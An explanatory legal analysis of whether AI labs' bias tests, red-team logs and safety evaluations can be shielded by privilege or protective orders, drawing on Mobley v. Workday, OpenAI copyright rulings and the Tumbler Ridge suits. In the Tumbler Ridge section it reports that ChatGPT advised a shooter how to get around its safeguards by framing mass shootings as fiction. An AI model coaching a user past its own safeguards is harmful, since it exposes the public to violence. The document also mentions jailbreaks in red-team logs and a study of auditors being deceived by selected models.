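The plaintiffs had argued that code is the work of data scientists, that regulations had dictated the testing parameters, and that adding a lawyer to a data file doesn't make technical work privileged. Workday answered with a detailed declaration from its in-house counsel. *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*, by Maatman, Brown and Underwood, quotes the facts that persuaded Judge Beeler: Workday's lawyers had "curated the data", the overall purpose was legal advice rather than business, and the company had not submitted the data to a regulator.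 Workday had also limited access to people who needed the material for legal advice. The judge said these facts amounted to more than "mere direction" by lawyers.

She distinguished *Upjohn* because that case concerned what employees told lawyers, whereas Workday's lawyers had selected the data themselves. She relied instead on *Suboh v. BellSouth* (2004), a federal court ruling from Georgia. According to *The Black Box Stays Partially Closed*, a newsletter from Houston Harbaugh, a firm that defends employers, *Suboh* held that the raw data behind a statistical analysis is not privileged, but a lawyer's choices about what to compile and how to analyse it can be. For instance, if a lawyer tests only data on applicants over 50 for sales jobs, anyone who sees the test set can guess which lawsuit the lawyer is worried about.

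That reasoning is stronger for the test set than for the results. A single figure for how often the software rejected older applicants reveals little about a lawyer's thinking, and a judge could order a company to produce the figure alone. The reasoning in *Suboh* also depends on the other side being able to analyse the raw data, but Judge Beeler also refused to order Workday to produce that data. Workday held the job applications for the employers that used its software, and she found that it did not control them because it had no legal right to obtain them on demand. The contract made the employers the owners, as CDF Labor Law (2026) notes, and let them ask a court to block disclosure. The plaintiffs had already subpoenaed some of the employers, who told them to ask Workday. Judge Beeler encouraged everyone involved to agree on a solution.

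A chatbot company would struggle to use that part of the ruling for ordinary consumer chats, which it collects under its own terms. It might succeed with chats from a business customer's product if the contract gives the customer ownership of them. But Federal Rule 34 covers records in a party's "possession" as well as those in its control. The district judge, Rita Lin, ordered Workday to address that point in June.

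The plaintiffs made three arguments for waiver, all of which failed:

- Workday had advertised its bias testing in a public "AI Fact Sheet". Judge Beeler held that mentioning the "mere existence" of the tests outside the lawsuit was not enough.
- Workday had not kept its audit data from 2023 and 2024.
- Workday had shown an outside auditor the 2023 test data for Spotlight, a tool it later acquired with the company HiredScore.

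The plaintiffs did win access to the reports on workforce demographics that Workday files with the federal government. Workday uses the same AI tools for its own hiring, so these reports could show whether it knew of disparities. A plaintiff suing a lab over an injury could similarly seek the lab's reports to regulators, which might prove what the lab knew even if it had also learned the same thing from a privileged test.

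On 24 June 2026 Judge Lin left the order in place, calling it "well-reasoned and not clearly erroneous or contrary to law", according to Houston Harbaugh. She reviewed it only for clear error, and it doesn't bind other judges. The order is still the most detailed federal ruling on privilege for tests of an AI product. Its reasoning doesn't depend on discrimination law, so lawyers for AI companies will cite it in injury cases.

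### Would the ruling cover red-teaming and launch tests?

A lab could reasonably argue that privilege covers its test results if lawyers direct the testing. Judge Beeler accepted that code and data can be privileged even though they are technical, and Favro believes that companies may now be able to claim privilege for prompts, outputs and training data if lawyers direct the work closely enough. Red-teaming also involves the kind of selection that mattered in *Mobley*. If a lawyer chose 200 conversations to learn whether a chatbot's replies to teenagers broke consumer-protection law, the choice would reveal what the lawyer thought a court might find unlawful.

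Eichen and colleagues reached a similar view before *Mobley*, when they knew of no ruling on the question. They expect privilege to apply to red-teaming that lawyers direct in order to advise on compliance with particular laws. They recommend separate teams for legal and business tests, a different vendor for each, and strict limits on who sees the legal results. They say openly that they recommend this because red-teaming leaves a long paper trail, which a plaintiff could use to prove that the company knew of a flaw.

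The same advice explains why most red-teaming would fall outside the privilege. Eichen and colleagues warn that courts don't protect routine work just because a lawyer takes part, and that tests of a system's general performance are hard to defend as legal work. Labs' system cards present pre-release tests as a way to find faults and decide whether to launch, and several labs have published policies committing them to test for dangerous capabilities. California's SB 53 also requires large developers to publish summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk. Workday could swear that its tests had no business use, but a lab's head of safety could hardly say that about an evaluation included in a launch memo.

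A lab would also find it hard to restrict access as Workday did, by confining the results to people involved in legal advice. Engineers can't fix a model if they don't know where it failed, so a lab that kept its self-harm test results with the lawyers would lose most of the tests' safety value. If it gave the results to the engineers, it would create evidence that the tests served to improve the product. The lab might argue that the engineers needed the results to carry out legal advice. Some judges would accept that for a narrow fix, but the argument is weaker for a dashboard that hundreds of employees can open.

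Labs also publish far more than Workday did. Workday's fact sheet said only that it tested for bias, while labs' system cards give actual results. A company can't claim confidentiality for a score it has published. To get the transcripts behind the score, plaintiffs could cite *United States v. Ruehle* (2009). The federal appeals court for California held that an executive's statements to company lawyers were not privileged because he made them for the lawyers to pass on to outside auditors. Tests that a lab runs in order to report the results look similar.

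The lab's best reply is that publishing part of a privileged analysis does not always waive privilege over the rest. In *In re von Bulow* (1987), a federal appeals court in New York held that a lawyer's book about a case waived privilege only for the conversations it disclosed, because nobody had used those conversations to gain an advantage in court. This helps a lab only if the tests were privileged to begin with.

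Disclosure to a government causes similar problems. *In re Pacific Pictures* (2012) holds that someone who voluntarily gives privileged material to the government can't withhold it from private opponents. Under Federal Rule of Evidence 502, waiver by disclosure to a federal agency extends to undisclosed material only if the waiver was intentional, the disclosed and undisclosed material concern the same subject, and fairness requires considering them together. A lab that gave an agency a flattering summary would therefore be at greater risk of this wider waiver than one that handed over everything.

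The closest ruling on AI prompts also favours plaintiffs. In the New York copyright litigation, OpenAI tried to withhold a spreadsheet of prompts and outputs, arguing that it reflected requests for legal advice. According to Favro, the court found in 2025 that the spreadsheet was a business document despite lawyers' apparent involvement. A typical red-team log is also a list of prompts and outputs, so it resembles OpenAI's spreadsheet more than Workday's lawyer-selected test set.

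### The data-breach reports

Judges have already dealt with this question in disputes over data breach reports. After a breach, a company wants to find and fix the vulnerability, but it also expects to be sued, so it often has its law firm hire the investigators. Most of these disputes concern work-product protection rather than attorney-client privilege, because litigation is so likely.

Target shielded its report by running two investigations, one for business purposes and one for its lawyers. Eichen and colleagues recommend this approach as a model for red-teaming. In 2017, Experian also shielded its report in a federal court in California. Its law firm had hired the investigators and did not give the full report to Experian's incident team.

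Capital One tried to keep a report on its data breach out of court and lost in 2020. It already had a contract with the security company Mandiant, and after the breach a law firm signed a new agreement with Mandiant for much the same work. About 50 employees, four regulators and an accounting firm received the report. The court held that Capital One would have commissioned a substantially similar report even without the prospect of a lawsuit. In 2021, the law firm Clark Hill claimed to have run two separate investigations, one for business purposes and one for litigation. The judge found little evidence of the business investigation and ordered Clark Hill to produce the report from the other.

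Under the reasoning in *Capital One*, a lab facing dozens of suits couldn't shield its test results even if it really does expect litigation over its next model, because it would test the model anyway. An incident report that engineers write after every serious failure would be unprotected for the same reason. A second inquiry, run by lawyers after a death, would be protected if the engineers don't use its report.

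Even work-product protection has a limit. After the Cambridge Analytica scandal, Facebook had a law firm lead a review of apps that might have misused people's data. In 2021 the highest court in Massachusetts agreed that most of what the state's attorney general wanted from that review was work product. But it held that she had shown a substantial need for the factual part, which she could not realistically reconstruct. A family could make the same argument about tests of a retired model that nobody can run again. The argument would not work against attorney-client privilege, which has no exception for need. That makes the privilege in *Mobley* more valuable to a company than the work-product protection in most breach cases.

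The table gives a rough estimate of how claims for a lab's records would fare. No court has ruled on most of them.

| Record | Claim to protection | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Transcripts behind a system card's scores | Weak | Engineers ran the tests to decide on release and to report them |
| Red-team logs from product testing | Weak | Staff use them to fix the model |
| Incident report for engineers | Weak | The company would write it without a lawsuit |
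| Launch memo with a section of legal advice | Partial | The company can redact the advice but must produce the rest |
| Test designed by lawyers and seen by few others | Strong | It closely resembles the tests in *Mobley* |
| Test that lawyers commission to defend a pending suit | Strong | It is work product, unless the company uses it in court |

### OpenAI's messages about the deleted books

Staff messages about a test may be easier to obtain than the test itself. The most detailed rulings on such messages concern pirated books. In 2018 an OpenAI employee downloaded copies of books from Library Genesis, or LibGen, an unauthorised online library. OpenAI turned the books into two datasets, Books1 and Books2, which it used to train GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 and deleted in mid-2022. Authors suing the company wanted to know why it had deleted the datasets.

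On 1 October 2025 Judge Wang rejected most of OpenAI's privilege claims over a group of Slack messages and emails, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Must Produce Slack Messages About IP Risks, Data Deletion* (2025). Two of the ten participants in one Slack conversation about deleting LibGen were lawyers, Jason Kwon and Che Chang. Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *OpenAI loses yet another discovery motion* (2025) reports that Judge Wang found most of the messages "plainly devoid of any request for legal advice". The only thing a lawyer did in the conversation was rename the channel from "excise-libgen" to "project-clear", and the judge held that the name change was not privileged either.

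This ruling should apply almost unchanged to injury cases, because privilege works the same way whatever the claim. If a safety team argues on Slack about launching a model with poor self-harm scores, adding a lawyer to the channel won't protect their messages. But the company could redact a message in which someone asks the lawyer whether the launch would be negligent.

A second dispute concerned messages that did involve legal advice. In March 2024, OpenAI's lawyers wrote that the company deleted the datasets "due to their non-use". In January 2025 its associate general counsel, Michael Trinh, testified that lawyers had been involved in the decision, and OpenAI's counsel stopped him from saying more. In June OpenAI tried to withdraw the letters that mentioned non-use. By late July it said it did not believe there was any non-privileged reason for the deletion.

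On 24 November Judge Wang ruled that OpenAI had waived privilege over its 2022 communications about the reasons for the deletion. She held that OpenAI had disclosed one supposedly privileged reason, had made its claims a "moving target", and had put its good faith at issue by denying that it willfully infringed copyright. *Magistrate Judge Wang rules v OpenAI again holding waived attorney client privilege* (Chat GPT Is Eating the World, 2025) called the order one of OpenAI's biggest discovery losses.

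The finding of waiver lasted ten weeks. At a hearing in January, Judge Stein said that OpenAI's wavering was "not a good look", according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Bid to Shield Lawyer Messages Vexes Copyright Judge* (2026), but he overturned the finding on 6 February. In *Opinion & Order* (2026), he reasoned that "non-use" was a fact about the datasets and revealed no legal advice, so disclosing it could not waive privilege. He found OpenAI's later statements "inartful" rather than a shifting claim of privilege. He was not reviewing the October order on the Slack messages.

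His first point helps AI companies, because a lab can announce that it withdrew a model over safety concerns without having to disclose its lawyers' advice on the withdrawal. It also helps plaintiffs, because if the reason for a decision is a fact, a witness has to give it. Judge Stein said OpenAI's counsel had improperly told Trinh not to answer a question about non-privileged facts. A family's lawyer who asks why a company shortened its safety testing should insist on hearing the business reasons, even if lawyers were present when they were discussed.

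### Relying on the tests in court

The longest part of the February opinion concerns at-issue waiver, under which a party that uses privileged advice to support its case can't hide the rest of that advice. Judge Stein held that OpenAI had not waived privilege merely by denying willful infringement, which the plaintiffs had to prove. It would waive it by offering evidence that its employees believed their conduct was lawful. OpenAI kept its privilege by promising not to present such a defence, although it may still dispute willfulness with other facts.

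In an injury case, making the equivalent promise could badly weaken a lab's defence. Workday kept its tests privileged partly because it had not argued in the lawsuit that its tools were unbiased, and Houston Harbaugh warns defence lawyers that making such an argument is the fastest way to lose the privilege. If OpenAI repeated to a jury its claim that GPT-4o passed thorough mental-health testing, and relied on tests it had withheld as privileged, the Raines would have a strong argument for seeing those tests.

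In a close California precedent, *WellPoint Health Networks v. Superior Court* (1997), an employer's lawyer had investigated a discrimination complaint. The appeals court held that such an investigation can be privileged, but that an employer who relies on it as a defense has to disclose it. A chatbot company facing a strict liability claim may have little choice but to rely on its safety testing, because California's risk-benefit test can require it to justify the design.

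The two-track approach could let a lab keep a bad test result from the jury. Suppose a lab's engineers test a model on short conversations and get a good score, while its lawyers commission a private test on long ones and get a bad score. The lab shows the jury only the engineers' test. Under Judge Stein's reasoning, the lab probably hasn't waived privilege, because it hasn't relied on privileged material. The plaintiff could still ask witnesses whether the model performed worse in long conversations, and the lab's lawyers couldn't knowingly let one of them lie. But if only the lawyers and their consultant had seen the bad score, the witnesses might not know about it.

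### Crime, fraud and self-criticism

Privilege does not cover communications that a client uses to commit or hide a crime or fraud. In the New York federal courts, the party seeking a communication must show probable cause to believe that it was meant to further the crime or fraud and did so. The federal appeals court for California requires more in civil cases. Under *In re Napster* (2007), the party must show that this exception to privilege more likely than not applies before a judge orders disclosure.

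The authors suing OpenAI invoked the crime-fraud exception without success. One lawyer said in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Risks Billions as Court Weighs Privilege in Copyright Row* that he had never seen anyone invoke it in a copyright case. Judge Wang read a sample of the messages in private and concluded that the discussions of deletion came after the alleged crime of downloading the books, so they could not have furthered it. Judge Stein agreed. OpenAI had also recovered versions of the datasets and handed them over, which weakened the authors' argument, though the authors say those versions are incomplete.

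Timing could work differently in an injury case. A company that sells a product it knows to be dangerous may be negligent, but that alone isn't fraud. If its lawyers helped it hide bad test results while it went on advertising the product as safe, the lawyers' advice would have furthered a continuing deception. In the best-known example, cigarette companies had routed some of their health research through lawyers, and in 1998 a Minnesota judge relied partly on this exception to order the release of about 39,000 documents. In 2025, a judge in Washington, D.C., applied the exception to advice from Meta's lawyers about research on teenagers. The states suing OpenAI for misleading consumers have a stronger basis for this argument than a family that pleads only negligence.

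Companies have sometimes asked courts to recognize a privilege for "self-critical analysis", which would protect honest internal reviews whether or not a lawyer took part. The idea began with a 1970 ruling on hospital staff meetings, and few courts have extended it to product safety. In *Dowling v. American Hawaiian Cruises* (1992), an injured seaman wanted the minutes of his ship's safety committee. The federal appeals court that covers California held that even if such a privilege existed, it would not protect routine safety reviews from before an accident. Pre-release evaluations closely resemble those reviews. The argument is weaker still in California's state courts, because only the legislature can create a privilege there, and a state appeals court rejected this one in *Cloud v. Superior Court* (1996).

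### Greg Brockman's journal

Some of the most candid writing about a company involves no lawyer. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, wrote about his work in a journal, parts of which became public in January 2026 through Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman. In one entry he asked himself, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?"

The plaintiffs in the copyright litigation then demanded the relevant parts. In their motion, by the law firm Susman Godfrey (2026), they argued that the journal showed OpenAI's commercial motives, which bear on fair use, and complained that OpenAI had never searched it despite earlier orders about personal communications. OpenAI suggested that it might not be able to collect a personal diary. The plaintiffs replied that a company can't disclaim control over notes its current president makes about work, particularly when it had already produced them in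 another case. OpenAI called the request a "severe invasion of privacy", according to *OpenAI Rips Bid For Exec's Personal Journal In IP Litigation* (Atkins, 2026).

Judge Wang ordered OpenAI to produce portions of Brockman's journal on 9 March. Bloomberg Law reported that she promised an opinion explaining her reasons, but none seems to have appeared, so other courts have only the result to guide them. The dispute was over whether OpenAI controlled the journal, not whether it was privileged. The argument about control should work equally well in an injury case, where a safety researcher's notebook could record doubts that were left out of the launch memo. Brockman's journal itself may not help families suing over GPT-4o. *The Secret Diary That Has Spilled Into the Musk vs. OpenAI Feud* (Cohen, 2026) reports his testimony that he stopped writing about OpenAI in it in 2023, the year before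 the model came out.

Testimony from other lawsuits can fill part of the gap. Judge Wang later ordered OpenAI to give the copyright plaintiffs four deposition transcripts from Musk's case, including those of Altman and Brockman. When OpenAI left out the exhibits, she threatened to fine it $100 a day, according to Chat GPT Is Eating the World. An injury plaintiff could ask for the same transcripts but would have to show that the questions touched on safety.

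### Outside evaluators as a source

Labs also have outsiders test their models, and a plaintiff can subpoena those outsiders directly. A confidentiality agreement between a lab and an evaluator doesn't block a subpoena, although it often leads to a protective order. The evaluator may have the prompts, the raw answers, its emails with the lab and the drafts of its report. Drafts can be especially useful. For example, the nonprofit evaluator METR disclosed in its 2025 report on GPT-5 that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the text. Its drafts would show what, if anything, OpenAI asked METR to change.

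Sharing a privileged test with an evaluator would normally waive the privilege. *United States v. Kovel* (1961) made an exception for specialists, such as the accountant in that case, whose help a lawyer needs to understand technical information. Eichen and colleagues therefore advise companies to have outside counsel hire the testers and to state in the contract that the work will support legal advice. Plaintiffs can expect little evidence from a tester hired that way. A company would find it much harder to claim the exception for an evaluator that publishes under its own name and chooses its own tests.

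Evaluators have some protection of their own. A federal judge must shield people outside the case from undue burden and significant expense, and may refuse to make an independent expert disclose opinions that no party requested. In *Cusumano v. Microsoft* (1998), a federal appeals court refused to give Microsoft interviews that two business professors had recorded for a book, treating the professors much like journalists. An evaluator could argue that lab staff would stop talking to it if courts released its notes. This argument is weaker for test transcripts because they contain no confidences from human sources.

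Government testers are harder to compel. The UK's AI Security Institute has tested several leading models before release, but an American subpoena has no force against a British government body. The plaintiff would have to send a request through diplomatic or judicial channels and might not get an answer. The plaintiff could much more easily obtain the lab's own copy of the institute's findings.

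### When the plaintiff's lawyers run the tests

Families' lawyers can test a chatbot too, and courts have protected this kind of work. In *Tremblay v. OpenAI* (2024), authors suing OpenAI quoted ChatGPT's answers in their complaint. OpenAI wanted all the prompts their lawyers had tried, including those that produced nothing useful. A magistrate judge ordered the authors to hand them over, but the district judge reversed. She held that the prompts were opinion work product because they contained "counsel's mental impressions and opinions" about how to question the model. Inside Class Actions, a blog by the law firm Covington, reports that another judge in the same federal district followed *Tremblay* in *Concord v. Anthropic* (2025) and protected both the prompts and the outputs.

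These rulings matter at least as much in injury cases, where the plaintiffs' lawyers may try hundreds of conversations before one goes badly. The company will want to see the others to show that the bad one was rare. OpenAI argued in 2024 that the New York Times had needed tens of thousands of attempts to get the results in its complaint. The protection doesn't cover exchanges that the plaintiffs quote. It also doesn't cover the work of an expert who testifies, as the Shell ruling on an expert's GPT-4o prompts indicates. A family can therefore have one expert explore privately and another run a fixed test for the jury, much like the two-track testing that lawyers recommend to labs.

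Families are better off leaving the testing to their lawyers. In *United States v. Heppner* (2026), Judge Jed Rakoff refused to protect 31 documents that a criminal defendant had created with Anthropic's Claude on his own initiative and later sent to his lawyers. Rakoff treated typing into the chatbot as disclosure to a third party, partly because the service's terms did not guarantee confidentiality. Under that reasoning, a mother who asks ChatGPT whether she has a case could have to hand over the conversation.

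When lawyers test a chatbot through an ordinary account, the company they are suing may log every prompt. *Tremblay* would give them grounds to object if the company searched for their account, but they would first have to find out about the search. They would be safer if the defendant agreed at the start of the case not to look for such accounts.

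## Who gets to see the records once they are produced?

A plaintiff who wins a motion to compel usually receives the records under a protective order. Federal Rule 26(c) lets a judge issue one for good cause, though the two sides normally negotiate the text and the judge signs it. The order binds the parties as well as their lawyers. In *Seattle Times v. Rhinehart* (1984), a newspaper being sued for defamation had obtained information through discovery. The Supreme Court let the judge bar the newspaper from publishing it, because the newspaper had gained access only through the court's process.

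### Tiers, experts and documents sent by mistake

Many courts offer a template protective order. One that fits AI cases is the *Stipulated Protective Order for Litigation Involving Patents*, which also covers trade secrets. It comes from the US District Court for the Northern District of California, which is hearing the Tumbler Ridge lawsuits. Under this template, the company that produces a document chooses its confidentiality tier. The "attorneys' eyes only" tier is for material whose disclosure would create "a substantial risk of serious harm" that milder limits could not prevent. An optional tier covers source code, which experts typically read on an isolated computer. The table applies the tiers to two kinds of record.

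| Tier | Who may read the record | Red-team logs | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidential | The plaintiff, the lawyers, experts, and witnesses during depositions | Most tests of a retired model | Too little protection |
| Attorneys' eyes only | Outside lawyers and experts, but not the plaintiff | Attacks that still work | Probably too little, because readers may hold copies |
| Source code | Outside lawyers and experts, on a secured computer | Rarely suitable | The likeliest tier, with changes |

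The choice of tier affects what a bereaved family can read. If OpenAI marked its red-team logs for attorneys' eyes only, the Raines might not be able to read them before deciding whether to settle. The template bans "mass, indiscriminate, or routinized designations." If the plaintiff challenges a label and the two sides can't agree, the company has at most 21 days from the challenge to ask the judge to keep it, or the label lapses.

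The protective order's source-code tier doesn't fit model weights well. It covers "formulas" and detailed descriptions of algorithms, but a file of billions of numbers isn't clearly either, so the parties should name weights explicitly in the order. The order should also set the terms for inspecting the model in a sandbox, because the expert would need to run the model rather than read the file.

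The template's definition of an expert could cause a family more trouble than the tiers. It excludes anyone who has ever worked for a party or a party's competitor, so a former Anthropic researcher could not serve as an expert against OpenAI unless the parties changed the text. Many of the people who know how to test a large model have worked at a lab. A California template, the Santa Clara County Superior Court's *Model Confidentiality Order* (2020), is more lenient. A party that picks a consultant employed by the defendant or a competitor must notify the other side, which can ask the judge to prevent or limit the disclosure.

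However, Santa Clara's template begins with the parties stating that the case "does not present any public health or safety concerns". A family suing over a chatbot's advice on suicide could hardly sign that. A better starting point might be the *Stipulated [Proposed] Protective Order* that the parties drafted in Christina Arlington Smith's suit against TikTok and Google in Los Angeles. It covers personal health and educational information as well as the usual business secrets, so it would protect the medical records a family has to hand over.

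Companies sometimes produce privileged documents by mistake. Under the federal rules, once the company notifies the plaintiff's lawyers that it claims privilege over a document, they must return, set aside or destroy it, and can't use it until a judge has ruled on the claim. A federal judge can also order in advance that producing a document doesn't waive privilege in that case or any other. California's state courts expect a lawyer who comes across an obviously privileged document to stop reading and tell the other side. In *Rico v. Mitsubishi* (2007), a suit over a rollover crash, the state's supreme court upheld the removal of the plaintiffs' lawyers, who had used the defence team's notes to question its experts.

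### Trade secrets

Federal judges usually put conditions on the disclosure of a trade secret and seldom block it completely. Rule 26(c) lets a judge order that a trade secret "not be revealed or be revealed only in a specified way", and a judge who thinks the plaintiff needs the record will normally allow disclosure with limits. In January 2025, a federal judge in California ordered OpenAI to give lawyers for a group of authors a dataset it had used to train GPT-4. The judge rejected OpenAI's argument that this posed too many security issues, according to Law360's *Tremblay et al v. OpenAI, Inc. et al*. Debevoise's *AI Discovery Battles Heat Up* (2025), a law firm's commentary, called the order the "first answer" to how much discovery courts would allow into AI companies' inner workings.

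California's state courts give trade secrets more protection. The state's Evidence Code lets a company refuse to disclose one unless the refusal would conceal fraud or cause injustice. In *Bridgestone/Firestone v. Superior Court* (1992), plaintiffs suing over a tyre failure wanted the formulas for the tyre's rubber, and the trial judge ordered the company to produce them under a protective order. The appeals court reversed, holding that the plaintiffs first had to show specifically why they needed the formulas to prove their case.

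This ruling comes from an injury case, so it applies directly to the coordinated ChatGPT suits. Weights resemble the rubber formulas, because an expert can often test the product without them. A family seeking the weights would therefore have to explain why supervised queries to the model are not enough, even if it accepted a strict protective order. A request for red-team logs should be easier to justify, since little else can show what the testers saw before launch.

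### When someone files a record with the court

If either side files a record with the court, the company needs a stronger reason to keep it secret. In California's federal courts, it must show "compelling reasons" to seal anything that is more than tangentially related to the merits of the case. For other filings, including many discovery motions, it needs to show only good cause.

The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Sealing and Other Pending Motions* (2026) applies this standard almost line by line. Authors had sued Anthropic in *Bartz v. Anthropic* over its use of pirated books, and Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín had to decide which evidence the public could read. She released user counts and computing costs because they were stale and helped readers understand the dispute. She also released a Slack comment about "dumping" the pirated files, and refused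 redactions that seemed to hide little except "points of embarrassment" and weaknesses in Anthropic's arguments. But she let the company redact exact quantities and prices, as well as passages in a 2024 document on evaluations.

One exhibit reported experiments on how training on books affected a model. The judge kept some of its graphs secret but released the text around them. A judge might divide the material differently in an injury case about how often a chatbot gives dangerous answers, because the failure rate is central to the merits and the public would have a stronger claim to see the numbers.

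Judges have been impatient with companies that seek to seal records mainly to avoid bad press. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, Judge Vince Chhabria's *Order re Meta's Sealing Requests* (2025) called one request "preposterous" and quoted a Meta employee's worry that media coverage of pirated data could weaken the company's position with regulators. Three months later, his *Order on Sealing Requests* (2025) let Meta hide the names of business partners but not its spending on generative AI. Both orders came in copyright litigation, but the sealing standard is the same whatever the claim. Embarrassment would not justify sealing a memo in which executives discuss a known safety flaw, and the memo's importance to the merits would weigh against sealing it.

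California's state courts also have a strict test for sealing, which requires an overriding interest that outweighs the public's right of access and that no less restrictive measure could protect. The test doesn't apply to discovery motions, so evaluation results attached to a motion to compel could stay confidential. The same results would have to pass the test if they were attached to a motion that asks the judge to decide the case.

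People outside a case can ask a judge to open sealed files. In Georgia, the radio host Mark Walters sued OpenAI for defamation over a false answer from ChatGPT. A technology law clinic at New York University asked the judge to unseal parts of the record, and the Superior Court of Gwinnett County's *Order Unsealing Records* (2025) granted the request. Neither Walters nor OpenAI opposed it, so the order is weak evidence of what a judge would do if a lab objected.

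### The Tumbler Ridge ruling

The fullest test of secrecy in an injury case concerns ChatGPT's conversations with the Tumbler Ridge shooter, who killed eight people. OpenAI had banned the shooter's account in June 2025, but the shooter opened another. The first seven suits were filed in April, and 30 more followed in September. British Columbia's premier, David Eby, blamed the new suits on OpenAI's decision to walk away from mediation, according to The Canadian Press' *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits* (2026). The new suits add an allegation that it was public relations officials who overruled OpenAI's safety team, according to OPB's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026).

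On 3 December 2026 Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley refused OpenAI and Altman's request to keep the chat logs sealed, according to The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026). She found that they had not shown specific, compelling reasons that outweighed the history of public access and the policies favouring disclosure. She called a "blanket" request "particularly inappropriate" because news coverage had already revealed many of the conversations. *Mother Jones*, for instance, had reported in September that ChatGPT advised the shooter on how to get around its safeguards by presenting mass shootings as fiction.

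OpenAI also relied on the Stored Communications Act, but Judge Corley held that OpenAI had failed to show that the Act applied to ChatGPT. The judge did not hold that the Act never applies to chatbots, so another company could still rely on it with a better argument.

OpenAI also argued for sealing based on British Columbia's privacy law and the continuing police investigation, but both arguments failed because nobody else supported them. The police had not asked for sealing, and the province opposed it. The motions had been pending for more than a month, and no person or body in British Columbia had claimed a privacy interest.

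The plaintiffs asked the judge to redact potential sexual content involving a minor. She declined because a central issue in the cases is how ChatGPT responded to someone who claimed to be a minor with mental health problems. She allowed narrow redactions, including "tactical advice and operational guidance" for making explosives or other weapons. The rest is due for release on 8 December, and the parties have 14 days to discuss a narrow proposal for filing the weapons conversations under seal. Federal rules also require anyone filing a document to reduce a child's name to initials and a birth date to the year.

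The ruling helps injured plaintiffs more than the copyright orders do, but it may not fully apply to a lab's test records. Unpublished evaluation transcripts would not already be in the news, and the lab could argue that competitors would learn from them. The lab would still have to identify, one by one, the passages whose release would harm it. A living user who objected to the release of his own chats would have a much stronger argument than OpenAI had here.

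### Records that are dangerous in themselves

Safety records can themselves contain dangerous information, as Judge Corley's exception for weapons guidance suggests, and ordinary protective orders barely address this problem. A transcript of a biological-risk test may contain steps towards making a pathogen. A red-team log may contain a working jailbreak, which is a prompt that gets a model past its safeguards, and records of self-harm tests may describe methods of suicide. A protective order restrains the lawyers who receive such records but not a hacker who breaks into their firm. The federal court's template requires only that the lawyers store protected records in a "secure manner", and suggests passwords in a footnote.

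Redaction works when the parties aren't disputing the dangerous details. For example, a jury deciding whether a chatbot should have discussed suicide methods needs to know that it did, and how readily, but not the dose it recommended. Redaction works less well when the parties disagree about whether the information was accurate or would have helped an attacker, because an expert then has to read the details.

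A written summary is safer to circulate, but it leaves the company to choose what to report. *Adversarial Multiplicity* (Chou, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) studies a similar weakness in audits of models that predict, for example, whether a borrower will repay a loan. A company can train many models of nearly equal accuracy and present the one whose prediction suits it. The researchers used this method to reverse the predictions for large fractions of cases on four standard datasets. An auditor who receives only documents and outputs can't detect the selection. Querying the model and examining its data and code isn't enough either, because the chosen model really does come from that data and code. An auditor can detect the selection only with both a plan written in advance and access to the data and code.

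A lab could run a hazardous test in ten ways and summarise only the most reassuring result. A judge could reduce that risk by requiring a list of every run, with its date, settings and score. The list would usually be much less dangerous to disclose than the transcripts of the runs.

Supervised viewing gives the plaintiff a better check. The plaintiff's expert, or a neutral one appointed by the court, reads the full transcripts on the lab's premises, takes no copies, and reports only conclusions that both sides have checked for dangerous detail. The Classified Information Procedures Act offers a useful standard for deciding when a summary is enough. It lets a judge in a criminal case replace classified material with a summary if the defendant keeps substantially the same ability to make a defence. The Act doesn't cover civil suits, but a civil judge could ask whether a summary leaves the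 plaintiff substantially as able to prove its case.

The judge should also examine whether disclosure would be as dangerous as the company claims. In the New York copyright litigation, OpenAI described parts of some filings as "highly sensitive technological markers that pose data security threats". Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Can’t Shield ‘Sensitive’ Files From Public Eye in IP Suit* (2025) reports that Judge Wang refused to seal them. In many injury cases, the records that are hardest to handle will never come up, because a biological-risk test, for example, has little to do with a teenager's suicide.

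### Other plaintiffs and regulators

Both court templates limit the use of protected records to the case in which the company produced them. A lawyer who represents two families in separate suits can't show the second family records from the first family's case without permission, but will know what to ask for in the second suit.

Sharing is easiest when one judge oversees several cases. In the New York litigation, Judge Wang ordered OpenAI to give the authors' class the same sample of 20 million chats that the newspapers had won, according to OpenAI's (2025) memorandum objecting to the order. Plaintiffs in separate courts have to ask for access. In *Foltz v. State Farm* (2003), the federal appeals court for California strongly favoured giving parties in related lawsuits access to existing discovery, so that they need not repeat the work. The judge in the first case can lift the restriction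 on sharing for a plaintiff who shows that the material is relevant, and the judge in the second case decides whether the plaintiff can obtain it in that case.

A court can still reject a request for being too broad. OpenAI asked for expert materials, written answers and deposition transcripts from the authors' suit against Meta. Magistrate Judge Robert Illman called this a "broad swath of information" and found it disproportionate to OpenAI's needs, according to Law360's *Judge Denies OpenAI's Bid For Discovery In Meta's IP Fight* (2025). A family should have a better chance if it asks for three named test reports on the model its son used.

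Regulators face similar limits. Under a typical protective order, a plaintiff's lawyer who found alarming test results could not volunteer them to the FTC. If the agency demanded them, the lawyer would have to warn the company, which could object. Criminal investigators have more power, because the federal appeals court for California held in *In re Grand Jury Subpoena Served on Meserve* (1995) that a grand jury subpoena overrides a civil protective order. A family that wants to be able to report a danger is better off negotiating an exception before it signs, since the company has little reason to agree to one afterwards.

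### Confidential settlements

A settlement can keep test records out of the public file. Adults who settle their own claims usually sign a private contract that no judge has to approve. The protective order stays in force after the case ends, and under Santa Clara's template the plaintiff then has 30 days to return or destroy most of the confidential material, so another family that sues has to request the records again.

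Class action settlements are more open because a judge must approve them. In *Bartz*, Judge Martínez-Olguín allowed only one redaction to the agreement itself: the number of authors who had to opt out before Anthropic could withdraw. But a settlement agreement mainly covers money and promises, so publishing it reveals little about what the company's tests found.

There are good reasons for secrecy. Families may not want strangers to read a dead child's conversations, and a company may pay more to a plaintiff who agrees to keep quiet. Confidentiality also helps plaintiffs get evidence. A company that expects every document to become public has reason to fight every request, but under a protective order it can hand over thousands of pages before anyone argues about which are really secret. However, secrecy leaves the product's other users exposed to a danger that the parties know about.

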